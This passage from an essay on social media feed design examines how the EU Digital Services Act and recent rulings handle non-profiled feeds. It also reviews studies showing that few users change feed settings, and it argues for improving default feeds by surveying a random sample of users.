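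The Act doesn't require platforms to make that option the default, and choosing it has little effect if the platform doesn't save the choice. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling but switched back to the profiled one when a user reopened the app. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

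The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025. The €120 million fine against X concerned its verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not the choice of feed. In February 2026 the Commission addressed feed design in a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive features, including endless scrolling, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations.

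Article 38 doesn't help much with Christiano's proposal. It gives Ruth the right to a feed that isn't based on profiling, and predicting what she would want on reflection is profiling. The article therefore doesn't entitle her to a feed that follows her considered judgment. The usual alternative to a profiled feed is chronological order, which showed people more untrustworthy content in the 2020 election experiments.

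The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting children are closer to the proposal. They advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want than to what their behavior suggests, and to turn off features such as autoplay by default.

### Most people leave the settings alone

All of these methods depend on people using them. One of the seven people who tried Compass without its prompts forgot it existed, and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Barua and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of users ever build a feed on platforms that allow it. Kim and colleagues add that people who do find the controls often don't understand how their choices will change what they see.

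Better controls may not change this, because many people open a feed to avoid making decisions. Five of Goyal and colleagues' ten participants said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for looking at one, and one of them would rather close the tab and open Reddit than curate. When every control was available, nine of the ten used the simple buttons and only four wrote a request in ordinary language. Some would make more effort when more was at stake; one, for example, would put a lot of work into a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food.

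Users can save work by adopting a feed someone else has made. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky has tens of thousands of these feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Ruth could follow one built by a journalist she trusts, but she could also pick one built by someone who shares all her mistakes.

Users who don't adjust a feed's controls get the default. If a control improves a user's feed by 10 points on a 100-point scale and 3% of users adopt it, the average improvement across all users is 0.3 points. Improving the default feed by one point for the other 97% would raise the average by 0.97 points, more than three times as much.

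A platform could ask some users to reflect on their feeds and use their answers to choose a better default for the rest. It could interview them, show them what their feeds contain and leave out, and train a model on their answers to predict what other users would say, much as YouTube does with its star ratings. The platform would have to choose these users at random and probably pay them, because people who volunteer to redesign their feeds are unlikely to want the same things as people who never open the settings.
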